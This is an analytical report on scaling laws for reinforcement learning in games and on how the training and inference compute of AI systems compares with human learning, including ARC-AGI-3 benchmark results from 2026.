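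A slow or expensive task also changes the best size of network. Hilton and colleagues write the total cost of training as proportional to

(N + Nₑ) × E

where N is the number of parameters in the network, E is the number of interactions, and Nₑ is the size of a network that would cost as much to run as one step of the task. If a step costs a hundred times as much as running the network, doubling the network adds only 1% to the bill. A developer should then use a larger network that learns more from each attempt. The experience ratio falls, but the computation for each hour of practice rises.

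Games also have an unambiguous score. No program can calculate how good a research plan or legal advice is, so a person has to judge it. At ten minutes each, rating every game in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run would take about 817,000 hours, or a year's work for 400 people. Cotra suggests training a second, smaller network to predict people's ratings and using its predictions as the reward. A modest number of ratings could guide a large number of attempts, provided that the predictions are also accurate for behaviour nobody has rated.

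In self-play, the opponent matches the learner's strength at every stage, so results stay close to even and each one carries nearly a full bit of information. On a 9-by-9 Hex board, the gap between random and perfect play is about 2,000 Elo points, so a random player would win about one game in 100,000. A beginner who played only the perfect player would gain about 0.0002 bits per game and would need more than 5,000 games to learn as much as from one even game. Engineering and medicine do not become easier for a novice in this way. Developers can arrange tasks in order of difficulty, but somebody has to build that sequence, whereas self-play produces it automatically.

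Finally, games are short. A person who practises for 10,000 hours can finish 10,000 one-hour games but only about five year-long projects. With so few results, the learner needs feedback during each project or a way to work out which decisions mattered. Researchers call how far ahead a learner has to track the consequences of its actions the "horizon length". Horizon length accounts for most of the spread in Cotra's estimates.

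### A bigger board

Experiments with Hex show what happens when only the size of a game changes. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with a version of AlphaZero on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and saved 2,800 copies of them at different stages of training. He calculated Elo ratings from 1,024 matches between each pair of copies and used MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, to set the rating of perfect play at zero.

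For each board size, he found the highest rating that any network reached with a given amount of training compute, C. Between random play and perfect play, these ratings follow a straight line:

rating = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × board size − 4,400

Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 500 points. A program with twice its opponent's compute wins about 70% of their games. Setting the rating to zero gives the compute needed for perfect play:

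log₁₀(C) = (4,400 + 430 × board size) ÷ 510

For a 9-by-9 board, this comes to 1.6e16 FLOP. Adding one row and one column multiplies it by about 7 (10^(430/510)).

An 11-by-11 board is two steps larger than a 9-by-9 board, so it should need about 49 times as much training compute, or 8e17 FLOP. Jones's tests give reason to trust an extrapolation this short. When he fitted the line only to small boards, it predicted the results on larger ones well, and the error shrank quickly with each board size he added. He could not check boards larger than 9 by 9 because MoHex does not play perfectly on them.

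A longer extrapolation is much less reliable. Jones also rated the same programs by their results against a single strong opponent, which gave slightly different numbers in the formula (600, 590 and 4,700). In this version, compute rises almost tenfold with each step. The two versions differ by a factor of about 3 on a 9-by-9 board, 6 on an 11-by-11 board and 75 on a 19-by-19 board. For the 19-by-19 board, the first version gives 4.4e24 FLOP and the second gives 3.3e26.

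The compute ratio changes enormously between the small board and the large one. The 1.6e16 FLOP for the small board equals 16 seconds of a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s, while the 4.4e24 FLOP for the large board is more than 100 times the computation in a person's 10,000 hours. The ratio would stay the same only if people needed 270 million times as much practice on the large board. Nobody has measured how human practice grows with board size, and people may never play perfectly on a large board, so even a reliable scaling law for machines gives only the machine side of the ratio.

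Jones also found that a program needs a minimum amount of compute before it improves on random play at all. This minimum rises with each step in board size, by a factor of four according to his text and about two according to his fitted numbers. A small experiment on a hard task may therefore show no learning. He also found that ten times as much training replaces about 15 times as much search during play. The training totals above all assume 64 simulations a move.

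### Two games that agree and one that does not

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, looked for similar laws in Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. The researchers trained networks with 4 to 256 neurons per layer, repeated every training run six times, and rated 1,326 programs for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago.

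They converted the ratings to playing strength, γ, using

rating = 400 × log₁₀(γ)

so that a player with twice the strength of its opponent wins two games out of three. They found that strength grows as a power of network size, N, when every network trains for as long as it needs, and as a power of compute, C, when the network is the best size for the budget:

γ ∝ N^0.88 and γ ∝ C^0.55

The first exponent was 0.87 in Pentago, and the second was the same in both games. Dividing the second by the first gives the exponent for the best network size, which grows as about C^0.62. The match between the games is surprising because a Connect Four player has at most 7 moves to choose from, while a Pentago player can have 288. Neumann and Gros suggest that games may fall into classes that share the same exponents.

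Hex evidently belongs to a different class, if such classes exist. Jones's slope of 510 points corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3 for compute. Gaining 500 rating points takes about ten times the compute in Hex and about 190 times in Connect Four or Pentago. Neumann and Gros do not know why. The networks differ as well as the games, since Jones varied depth and width, while Neumann and Gros varied only width.

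Under Neumann and Gros's scaling law, the best networks for the compute DeepMind used would be up to 100 times larger than those of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Neumann and Gros think DeepMind's networks may have been too small, because both systems improved very little late in training. But Go and chess are much larger games than the ones they studied, DeepMind used a different type of network, and a larger network would have taken longer over each move in a match. Until someone trains Go programs of many sizes, we can't tell whether DeepMind wasted compute or the law does not apply to Go.

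### Measuring skill in units of compute

Two-player games have a natural scale of skill, because the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning. Most tasks have only a score, which can rise unevenly as skill improves. In StarPilot, the shooting game in Hilton and colleagues' comparison of people and networks, a player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points but little more to average 15 or 20. A plot of score against compute is therefore bumpy and hard to extrapolate.

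Hilton and colleagues avoided this problem by defining *intrinsic performance*. This is the least compute with which any network in the same family, whatever its size, could have reached the same average score. Suppose that a network averages 15 points after 5e16 FLOP of training, and that a network of the ideal size would have got there with 1e16. Its intrinsic performance is 1e16. In every task they tried, this quantity followed the same formula, once they left out the start of training:

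I^(−β) = (N꜀ ÷ N)^α + (E꜀ ÷ E)^ε

I is the intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of interactions. N꜀, E꜀, α and ε are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each task, and β follows from

1/β = 1/α + 1/ε

The first term on the right shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as practice increases. When the network is too small, the first term is much larger than the second, and more practice barely helps. Since compute is roughly proportional to N × E, there is a best way to divide any budget between the two. The best network size grows as compute to the power of

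1 ÷ (1 + α/ε)

This exponent was between 0.40 and 0.65 for StarPilot and two similar games, about 0.76 for one-on-one Dota 2, and between 0.66 and 0.80 for recognising handwritten digits. Language models fall in the same range: an early measurement gave about 0.73 and a more careful one gave 0.50. Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the exact values, because they could not tune every training run separately. They think careful experiments might give about 0.5 for every task.

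The exponents describe only how the best network size grows with compute. The amount of compute at which a given size is best varies far more between tasks. In the fitted equations, a network with a million parameters is the best size for a budget of about 5e14 FLOP on digit recognition and about 1e18 FLOP on Dota 2, so it has to train about 2,000 times as long on Dota 2 before its size is the best one. Earlier researchers had found a factor of only about 20 between language and small images.

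Uncertainty about the exponent also matters for forecasts of brain-sized models. Hilton and colleagues' equation for one-on-one Dota 2 applies only to networks of up to about 2 million parameters, which is the best size for about 3e18 FLOP. Cotra's transformative model has about 3e14 parameters. Extending the Dota 2 line that far gives 1.5e29 FLOP with an exponent of 0.76 and 6e34 with an exponent of 0.5. Neither figure is a forecast, but they differ by a factor of 400,000, and researchers have yet to measure the exponent precisely.

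### What a longer horizon costs

Cotra's main hypotheses use this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP needed to run the model for one subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of separate pieces of evidence the model needs to learn from. H, the *effective horizon length*, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. With her central values of F = 1e16, P = 3e14, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, a one-second horizon gives 6.5e30 FLOP and a one-year horizon gives 2e38. The horizon therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap between her lowest and highest median estimates for these hypotheses. She called it her biggest source of uncertainty and found every value from one second to several years plausible.

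She thought a long horizon might be necessary because a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. Evolution seems to have given people this ability over generations that lasted months or years. It might take a similar amount of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

But a task that lasts a long time need not have a long effective horizon. A model can imitate experts, or learn from people who reward steps that tend to pay off later. The part of a task that requires looking far ahead may also be simple. Cotra imagines a creature with a complicated body that earns a reward if it walks left for 10,000 steps. Learning to walk is difficult, but the lesson "keep going left" takes very little to store. If one parameter in a thousand deals with direction and the rest deal with walking, the average horizon is

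(999 × 1 + 1 × 10,000) ÷ 1,000 = 11 steps

Cotra reports that OpenAI Five played Dota 2 well with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although a match lasts 20 minutes or more. It fought so well that it could beat people with mediocre long-term strategy, so Dota 2 is weak evidence about work that depends on long-term strategy.

Hilton and colleagues tested how the horizon affects training in a deliberately artificial task. At each step, the network sees a random handwritten digit and earns one point for naming it correctly. No answer affects any later digit, so the ideal learner would credit each answer only with its own point. The researchers instead set the training algorithm to credit each answer with later points too, at a weight that shrinks by a factor γ with every step. They chose

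γ = 1 − 2 ÷ (h + 1)

where h is the horizon. The later points tell the network nothing about the answer, so they act as noise. Compared with the variance of a single point, the variance of this noise is

γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = (h + 1/h − 2) ÷ 4

which is zero for a horizon of 1 and about 64 for a horizon of 256. The network can cancel out extra noise by averaging over proportionally more samples. The number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy should therefore be

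a + b × h

where a is the cost of learning to recognise digits and b is the cost that each step of horizon adds. Hilton and colleagues trained networks until they named 99% of digits correctly, with horizons from 1 to 256, and the results followed this line closely. The fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, a longer one even reduced the number of samples, which they think may reflect a badly tuned setting.

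Cotra's formula has no constant term, so doubling the horizon always doubles the compute. A constant would make a large difference when scaling up from tasks with short horizons. Suppose, for illustration, that the constant adds as much data as 1,000 seconds of horizon. Going from a horizon of one second to 100 seconds would then raise the amount of data by 10%, compared with 100-fold under Cotra's rule. Going from one second to one year would raise it about 31,500-fold instead of 31.5 million-fold. But going from a day to a year would raise it about 360-fold, almost the same as under her rule. The experiment therefore supports her assumption for horizons that are already long. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether any realistic tasks have a constant small enough to ignore.

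The digit task leaves out much of what makes long projects difficult. The network receives each point immediately and never has to explore to find out what earns a reward. In a real project, early decisions change which choices are available later, and there may be no feedback until the end. Cotra meant the effective horizon to cover such sparse and noisy feedback too, but the experiment gives no figure for it. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that the horizon can't be used in practice to estimate the compute for transformative AI, because it is hard to measure accurately and because methods such as training on easier tasks first can reduce the compute by an unknown amount.

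### Predicting runs a hundred times larger

Most of these studies fitted a curve to completed runs. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind made predictions and then trained larger systems to check them. They used StarPilot and Craftax, a game of exploring and fighting across several levels.

Researchers first searched for the best training settings at budgets between 1e14 and 1e17 FLOP. Using those settings, they trained networks of different sizes, fitted laws for the best size and the resulting strength, and compared the predictions with runs at 1e18 and 1e19 FLOP. To rate systems that play alone, they had every system play the same reserved set of levels and counted the one with the higher score on each level as the winner. The resulting Elo ratings rose by 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax for each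 tenfold increase in compute.

At 1e18 FLOP, ten times the largest budget used for the fit, the predicted best network size was 31% too large in StarPilot and 3% too large in Craftax, and the predicted ratings were within 45 points of the measured ones. At 1e19 FLOP, the predicted ratings were about 80 points too high in both games. A player with the predicted rating would beat the real system in about 61% of games, which is a good result for a prediction at 100 times the largest budget used for the fit. The Craftax system scored 54.0% on the game's benchmark, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published system, but it trained on 135 billion frames and the earlier system trained on 4 billion.

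The measured ratings still suggest that progress was slowing. Between 1e18 and 1e19 FLOP, the rating rose by about 200 points in StarPilot and only about 100 in Craftax, compared with a predicted 224. The largest runs used a single network size, and a better size might have brought the gains closer to the prediction. If the slowdown is real, the law would become less accurate with each further tenfold increase in compute.

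Average scores were much harder to predict than ratings. In Craftax, the researchers could not fit a good line to the scores even within the range they had measured. A rating shows only which of two systems is better, so a law for ratings can't be used to predict how much of a task a future system will complete. It also can't be used to predict when the system will match a human expert, unless people play the same levels and are rated too.

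Zheng and colleagues also found reason in Craftax to doubt that such laws exist for every task. A larger network beat a smaller one at 1e14 FLOP, fell behind at 3e14, and led again at 1e15. They attribute this to a rule of the game: players must normally defeat at least eight enemies before leaving a level, but the exit from the first level is always open. The network first learned to fight, because that was easier. It later learned to go straight to the next level, which earned more reward, and stopped fighting.

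A network needs more capacity to add a skill, but it can reuse existing capacity to replace an old skill with a new one. The smaller network then had the advantage because it could play more games for the same compute. Records of which achievements the networks unlocked fit this explanation, though Zheng and colleagues present it as a conjecture. Replacing skills in this way resembles ray interference, a known problem in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another.

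Open-ended work has many rewards that compete in this way, and the order in which a learner discovers them depends on both the task and the training method. Zheng and colleagues tried only one method and expect that others might scale differently. Even when a law fits well overall, the trend can reverse over some stretches, and a forecaster who measured during one of them would draw the wrong conclusion.

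### One family of tasks at a time

The table gives the exponent for the best network size in each set of experiments and the increase in compute it implies for a network ten times as large.

| Task | Exponent | Compute for a network ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.62 to 0.63 | About 40 times |
| StarPilot, Hilton and colleagues | 0.54 to 0.65 | 35 to 70 times |
| StarPilot, Zheng and colleagues | 0.44 | 190 times |
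| Craftax | 0.43 | 210 times |
| One-on-one Dota 2 | 0.76 | 21 times |
| Language models | 0.50 to 0.73 | 23 to 100 times |

StarPilot appears twice with different exponents, although both teams varied the width of similar networks. They used different training algorithms and tuned them differently, so the exponent depends on the method as well as the game. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) surveyed more than 50 studies in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* and also found that scaling laws do not always generalise across network designs and training strategies.

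Extrapolation has worked when only one thing changed, such as the size of a Hex board or the budget for StarPilot, and the change was modest. It has not worked between families of tasks, even when their exponents look similar. A compute ratio depends on the total compute needed to reach a standard, which depends on the starting point as well as the exponent. The starting points for digit recognition and Dota 2 differ by a factor of about 2,000. We therefore cannot infer from the ratio for Go alone whether the ratio for running a company would be one, a thousand or a millionth.

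The alternative is to run small experiments on the long task itself. For their games, Zheng and colleagues tried 7 learning rates, 7 batch sizes and 4 network sizes at each of 7 budgets, a total of 1,372 combinations, and trained several systems for most of them. That is practical when a game takes seconds to simulate. If one attempt at a task lasts a year, collecting the data to fit a scaling law could take longer than building the system.

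## Can a general model learn a new game as cheaply as a person?

A general model can already learn some new games in as few moves as a person, but it probably can't yet do so with as little computation. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played puzzle games designed to be unfamiliar, and on 96% of levels it used fewer moves than a typical person who completed them. Judging by the price of the runs, the model did perhaps 70 times as much arithmetic on each game as a player's brain. That excludes the computation used to train the model, and how much of it to count toward one game depends on how many skills share it.

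A general model, like a person, starts learning a new game with a great deal of knowledge, so comparing it with a person is fairer than comparing AlphaGo Zero or OpenAI Five with one.

### What players already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much people rely on knowledge they bring to a game. They changed a sample game's graphics in several ways, each of which hid one kind of visual information that players could use. Some changes slowed people drastically, for example from 2 minutes to more than 20. The most important knowledge was very general, such as the expectation that objects are important and that the way things look is consistent.

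At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain performs 1.2e17 FLOP in 2 minutes and 1.2e18 in 20, so this visual knowledge saved players at least nine-tenths of the computation. Prior knowledge as a whole probably saves more, since people playing the altered game presumably still knew that keys move things and that games have goals. A network with random parameters starts without that knowledge. But unfamiliar graphics can also mislead players, which may explain part of the slowdown.

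A factor of ten is small compared with how much more practice machines need than people. Hilton and colleagues estimated that an untrained network needs about 10,000 times as much practice as a person to reach the same score in StarPilot. If hiding visual knowledge also slowed people tenfold in that game, the network would still need 1,000 times as much practice as they would. People's other knowledge or a better way of learning would have to explain the rest of the gap.

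### What a fast learner might cost to train

Cotra doubted that researchers could write a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. After decades of use, the standard algorithm still didn't need much less data. She thought meta-learning was more likely to work. In meta-learning, the standard algorithm trains a network on many different tasks until the network itself becomes good at learning new ones. She believed evolution had done something similar for animals, since dogs and crows can learn tricks their ancestors never needed.

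In 2020 she saw only limited success with this approach. GPT-3 could learn language tasks from a few examples, but mostly ones that a person would understand from a description and finish in under a minute. No model could learn something that takes a person several minutes to learn, such as a new video game.

She estimated what it would cost to train one. She thought a model much smaller than a mouse's brain might be unable to learn complex behaviour at all, and she put a mouse's brain at about 1e12 FLOP/s. She therefore assumed a model a tenth of that size, running at 1e11 FLOP/s with about 3e9 parameters. A person needs several hours to learn to play an unfamiliar game well, and she assumed an effective horizon of one hour of play. Her formula for training compute, the one behind her estimates for transformative AI, then gives

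3,600 seconds × 1e11 FLOP/s × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 = 2e25 FLOP

At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, this would cost $200 million. (Her printed formula has 1e11 parameters, which would give about 4e26 FLOP and $4 billion, but her total matches 3e9 parameters.) The model would play for about 65 billion hours, or more than 7 million years. She wasn't surprised that nobody had paid for this, because a model that learns video games quickly is not worth much by itself.

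A cheaper version should already have existed if it worked. Evolution searched only over genomes, and a mouse's genome holds about 7.5e8 bytes, the same as a person's. If training has to settle only that many numbers, and each takes one hour of play, the total is

3,600 seconds × 1e11 FLOP/s × 7.5e8 = 2.7e23 FLOP

The training would cost about $2.7 million by this calculation, though Cotra gives $2.25 million. Laboratories had already spent similar amounts on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar. Yet despite various attempts, no model could learn complex skills such as games in several minutes of play, and Cotra took this as substantial evidence that training at this price would not be enough. The evidence is weaker if the earlier attempts lacked variety, because a model trained for 750 million hours on a handful of games would learn those games but might not become better at learning others.

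In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind used meta-learning to train an agent on a huge variety of tasks in a simulated 3D world. The agent then adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people did. The new tasks took place in the same kind of simulated world, so the agent's ability was narrower than being able to learn any video game.

At the growth rate used earlier, the largest training runs passed 2e25 FLOP around the end of 2023. They don't directly test Cotra's estimate, which was for a small model trained only to learn games, because they produced much larger language models. Even so, these models did very badly when first tested on a large set of unfamiliar games in 2026.

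### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a new player

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that tests how quickly a person or an AI system can learn something new. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal.

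The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. They tested whether one program could solve two of their games while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They also required that random moves solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

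Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them solved every level on their first attempt. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, though many participants failed. A successful attempt took a median of 8.1 minutes, or 4.9e17 FLOP if the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s.

The score for a completed level is

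(h ÷ a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle. People who gave up don't count, so the baseline on a hard level describes the more successful players. An AI that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. ARC Prize stops the AI after five times the human median, at which point a completed level would be worth only 4%.

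Later levels count for more, with the fifth weighted five times as heavily as the first. The AI gets a little extra credit for beating the baseline, but its score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. The final score is the average over all the games. An AI could therefore score 50% by solving half of the games efficiently or by solving all of them with about 40% more actions than people.

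In this report's terms, h ÷ a is the inverse of an experience ratio, with experience measured in actions. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure the compute ratio, because it does not count reasoning between moves. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that compute, time and risk are also resources, but deliberately uses actions as a proxy for all of them.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The best score rose quickly in 2026. The scores below are for the 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished and uses to test commercial models.

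| Date | Model | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official test | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Official test | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 was the leading model in July and had completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both of Astra's results.

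A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write after each move. Models from different companies run under the same conditions with this harness, so Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with theirs. It shows that a general model can learn many unfamiliar games efficiently when it has to manage its own memory. It doesn't mean that Astra solved 62.7% of the games, because both failures and inefficient successes lower the score.

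The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI built for its own models. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, condenses a long history so the model can keep working from it. With these, Astra at maximum reasoning scored 98.6% and used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. By comparison, OpenAI Five needed about 39,400 times as much practice as a person, though it learned a much harder game from scratch.

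Memory seems to have been a larger obstacle than reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same two features. People remember their own reasoning during a game, so the Provider Adapter result is arguably the better comparison with human players.

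The 99.9% is not a fair measure of progress since earlier models, however. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large gain.

A harness can also do part of the player's work. In early tests on a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, but on another game it scored 0% both ways. The Duke team developed the harness using a few of the public games, and its methods failed on some of the others. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general settings available to all of a provider's customers, as long as the company reports them and the cost, but rejects harnesses made for the benchmark. OpenAI's two features meet his condition.

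Both scores come from games with fixed rules and a definite way to win. Most people who finish these games do so in minutes. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim the model has general human-level ability, because the games leave out the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The games also provide little evidence about skills that take a person years to learn.

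### How much computation each game takes

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra therefore cost about 20 times as much per game as a tester who completed it.

OpenAI has not published the FLOP behind these runs, so they can only be estimated from the price. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the rate used earlier for AlphaGo Zero, $342 buys 3.4e19 FLOP, which is 70 times what a brain performs in 8.1 minutes. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Newer chips perform more FLOP per dollar, which would raise it, but the price also covers OpenAI's other costs and any profit, which would lower it. The two amounts would be equal if the brain ran at about 7e16 FLOP/s, near the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

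ARC Prize also compares Astra's bill with the cost of the electricity a brain uses. A 20-watt brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth per game, so Astra's bill was about 500,000 times higher. This exaggerates the difference, because it compares the full price of a commercial service with only the cost of a brain's electricity.

A model that thinks more can use less computation in total. In the Standard harness, Astra cost $49,791 and scored 35.2% with no reasoning, but cost $26,098 and scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning. This is probably because a model that thinks before it acts makes fewer moves, and it has to process the state of the game again for each move.

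The annual ARC Prize competition, on the contest site Kaggle, runs each system offline on one graphics chip for at most nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). At 1e14 FLOP/s, the chip can perform 3.2e18 FLOP in that time, or 5.9e16 FLOP for each of the 55 games that ARC Prize reserves for the competition. This is about an eighth of what a brain performs per game. A system that matched human action counts within this limit would learn a new game with less computation than a person, not counting its earlier training.

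A small network without general knowledge won an early contest, a 2025 preview with three hidden games. It learned during play which actions would change the screen and used this to search the possible moves more efficiently. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. This score can't be compared with those of the later models because the preview used a different and much smaller set of games.

### Spreading the cost of training

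The figures for Astra count only the computation during play. To include its training, suppose that T is the model's training compute, N is the number of skills that share it and m is the compute needed to learn one more skill. Then

compute per skill = T ÷ N + m

If a person learns the same skill with h FLOP, the two are equal when

N = T ÷ (h − m)

A general model can make up for its training compute by learning many games only if it uses less computation per new game (m) than a person does (h). On the price-based estimate, Astra's m for an ARC-AGI-3 game is 3.4e19 FLOP and a person's h is 4.9e17 FLOP. Astra would then use more computation than the person however many games it learned, even excluding its training.

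The next table is based on the assumption that learning one more skill takes no compute, which gives the smallest possible N. T is 5e26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, because there is no published figure for Astra.

| What the person learns | Human computation (FLOP) | Skills needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| An ARC-AGI-3 game, 8.1 minutes | 4.9e17 | 1 billion |
| An hour of a new video game | 3.6e18 | 140 million |
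| An expert skill, 10,000 hours | 3.6e22 | 14,000 |
| An expert skill, counting the whole life to about 32 | 1e24 | 500 |

The last row counts all of the brain's computation through childhood and early adulthood toward learning a single skill. If the brain runs at 1e17 FLOP/s, a model would need to learn only 140 skills to expert level for its training compute per skill to match the computation a person's brain does in 10,000 hours of practice.

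Cotra's small game-learner has a much lower m, because an hour of play at 1e11 FLOP/s takes 3.6e14 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of what a brain performs in that time. Its 2e25 FLOP of training would have to be spread over about 5.6 million games to match the computation of a person who spends an hour on each. A person would need more than 600 years of nonstop play to do that.

### Is sharing the cost fair?

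The main argument for dividing a model's training compute among all its skills is that human learning is already counted this way. A person can learn a game in eight minutes because of years of earlier learning, which the human figure leaves out because it serves every other skill too. A model's training also serves everything the model can do, so counting all of it toward one game would be inconsistent.

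Unlike a person, a trained model can be copied. Fourteen thousand people who each practise Go for 10,000 hours together perform 5e26 FLOP, as much as the training run in the table. Copies of a model that learned Go once could do the work of all of them. For a skill that many people need, N can therefore count the people who would otherwise have to learn it, so a general model breaks even much sooner.

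But N depends on what counts as a skill, and there is no agreed list. If the 55 ARC-AGI-3 games are 55 skills, a training run of 5e26 FLOP is 9e24 FLOP per game, nearly 20 million times a person's total. If they are one skill, the figure is 55 times higher. Someone who splits the model's abilities into billions of tiny skills can make the compute per skill as small as they like.

Comparing a general model with specialised systems is a better test of whether general training saves computation than comparing it with people. KataGo learned Go from scratch with 1.5e21 to 3.6e21 FLOP, so a general training run of 5e26 FLOP uses as much computation as training 140,000 to 330,000 such systems. Unless the general model replaces at least that many, it uses more computation than training a separate system for each skill. This comparison works only for skills like Go, which have a fast simulator and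 a clear winner. Most work has no specialised system like KataGo, and a general model may be the only kind that can learn it.

A model can also seem to learn a new skill with little computation because it practised something very similar in training. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could provide such practice for the earlier ARC puzzles. A model writes new puzzles of the same kind, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the successful reasoning, perhaps for millions of puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers in ARC puzzles to the correct colours, though the prompt did not mention ARC or the colours.

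In the formula, this kind of practice moves computation from m to T. If T is spread over thousands of unrelated skills, almost none of the computation spent practising for one skill is counted toward that skill. A fair account would count the computation spent on practice puzzles only toward the puzzles. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to prevent this problem by publishing only 25 of its games and making the hidden ones different and harder. This makes it less likely that a model has practised for the test, but a developer could still train on games of the same general kind.

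Adding a skill can also require much more than running the model. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the reasoning models of early 2026 did well in fields where they already had enough knowledge and a computer could check their answers exactly. Developers had to collect the knowledge and build the checks for each new field. Astra's results are evidence that a newer model can handle a short puzzle game without such preparation. A skill that takes a person 10,000 hours to learn could take a model anywhere from almost no extra computation to another large training run.

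A company that already has a general model has already spent T, so it only has to consider m when it decides whether to teach the model another game. A forecaster who wants to know how much compute it takes to create a fast learner needs T, because dividing T by the number of skills the model learns afterwards does not reduce the compute needed for the first training run.
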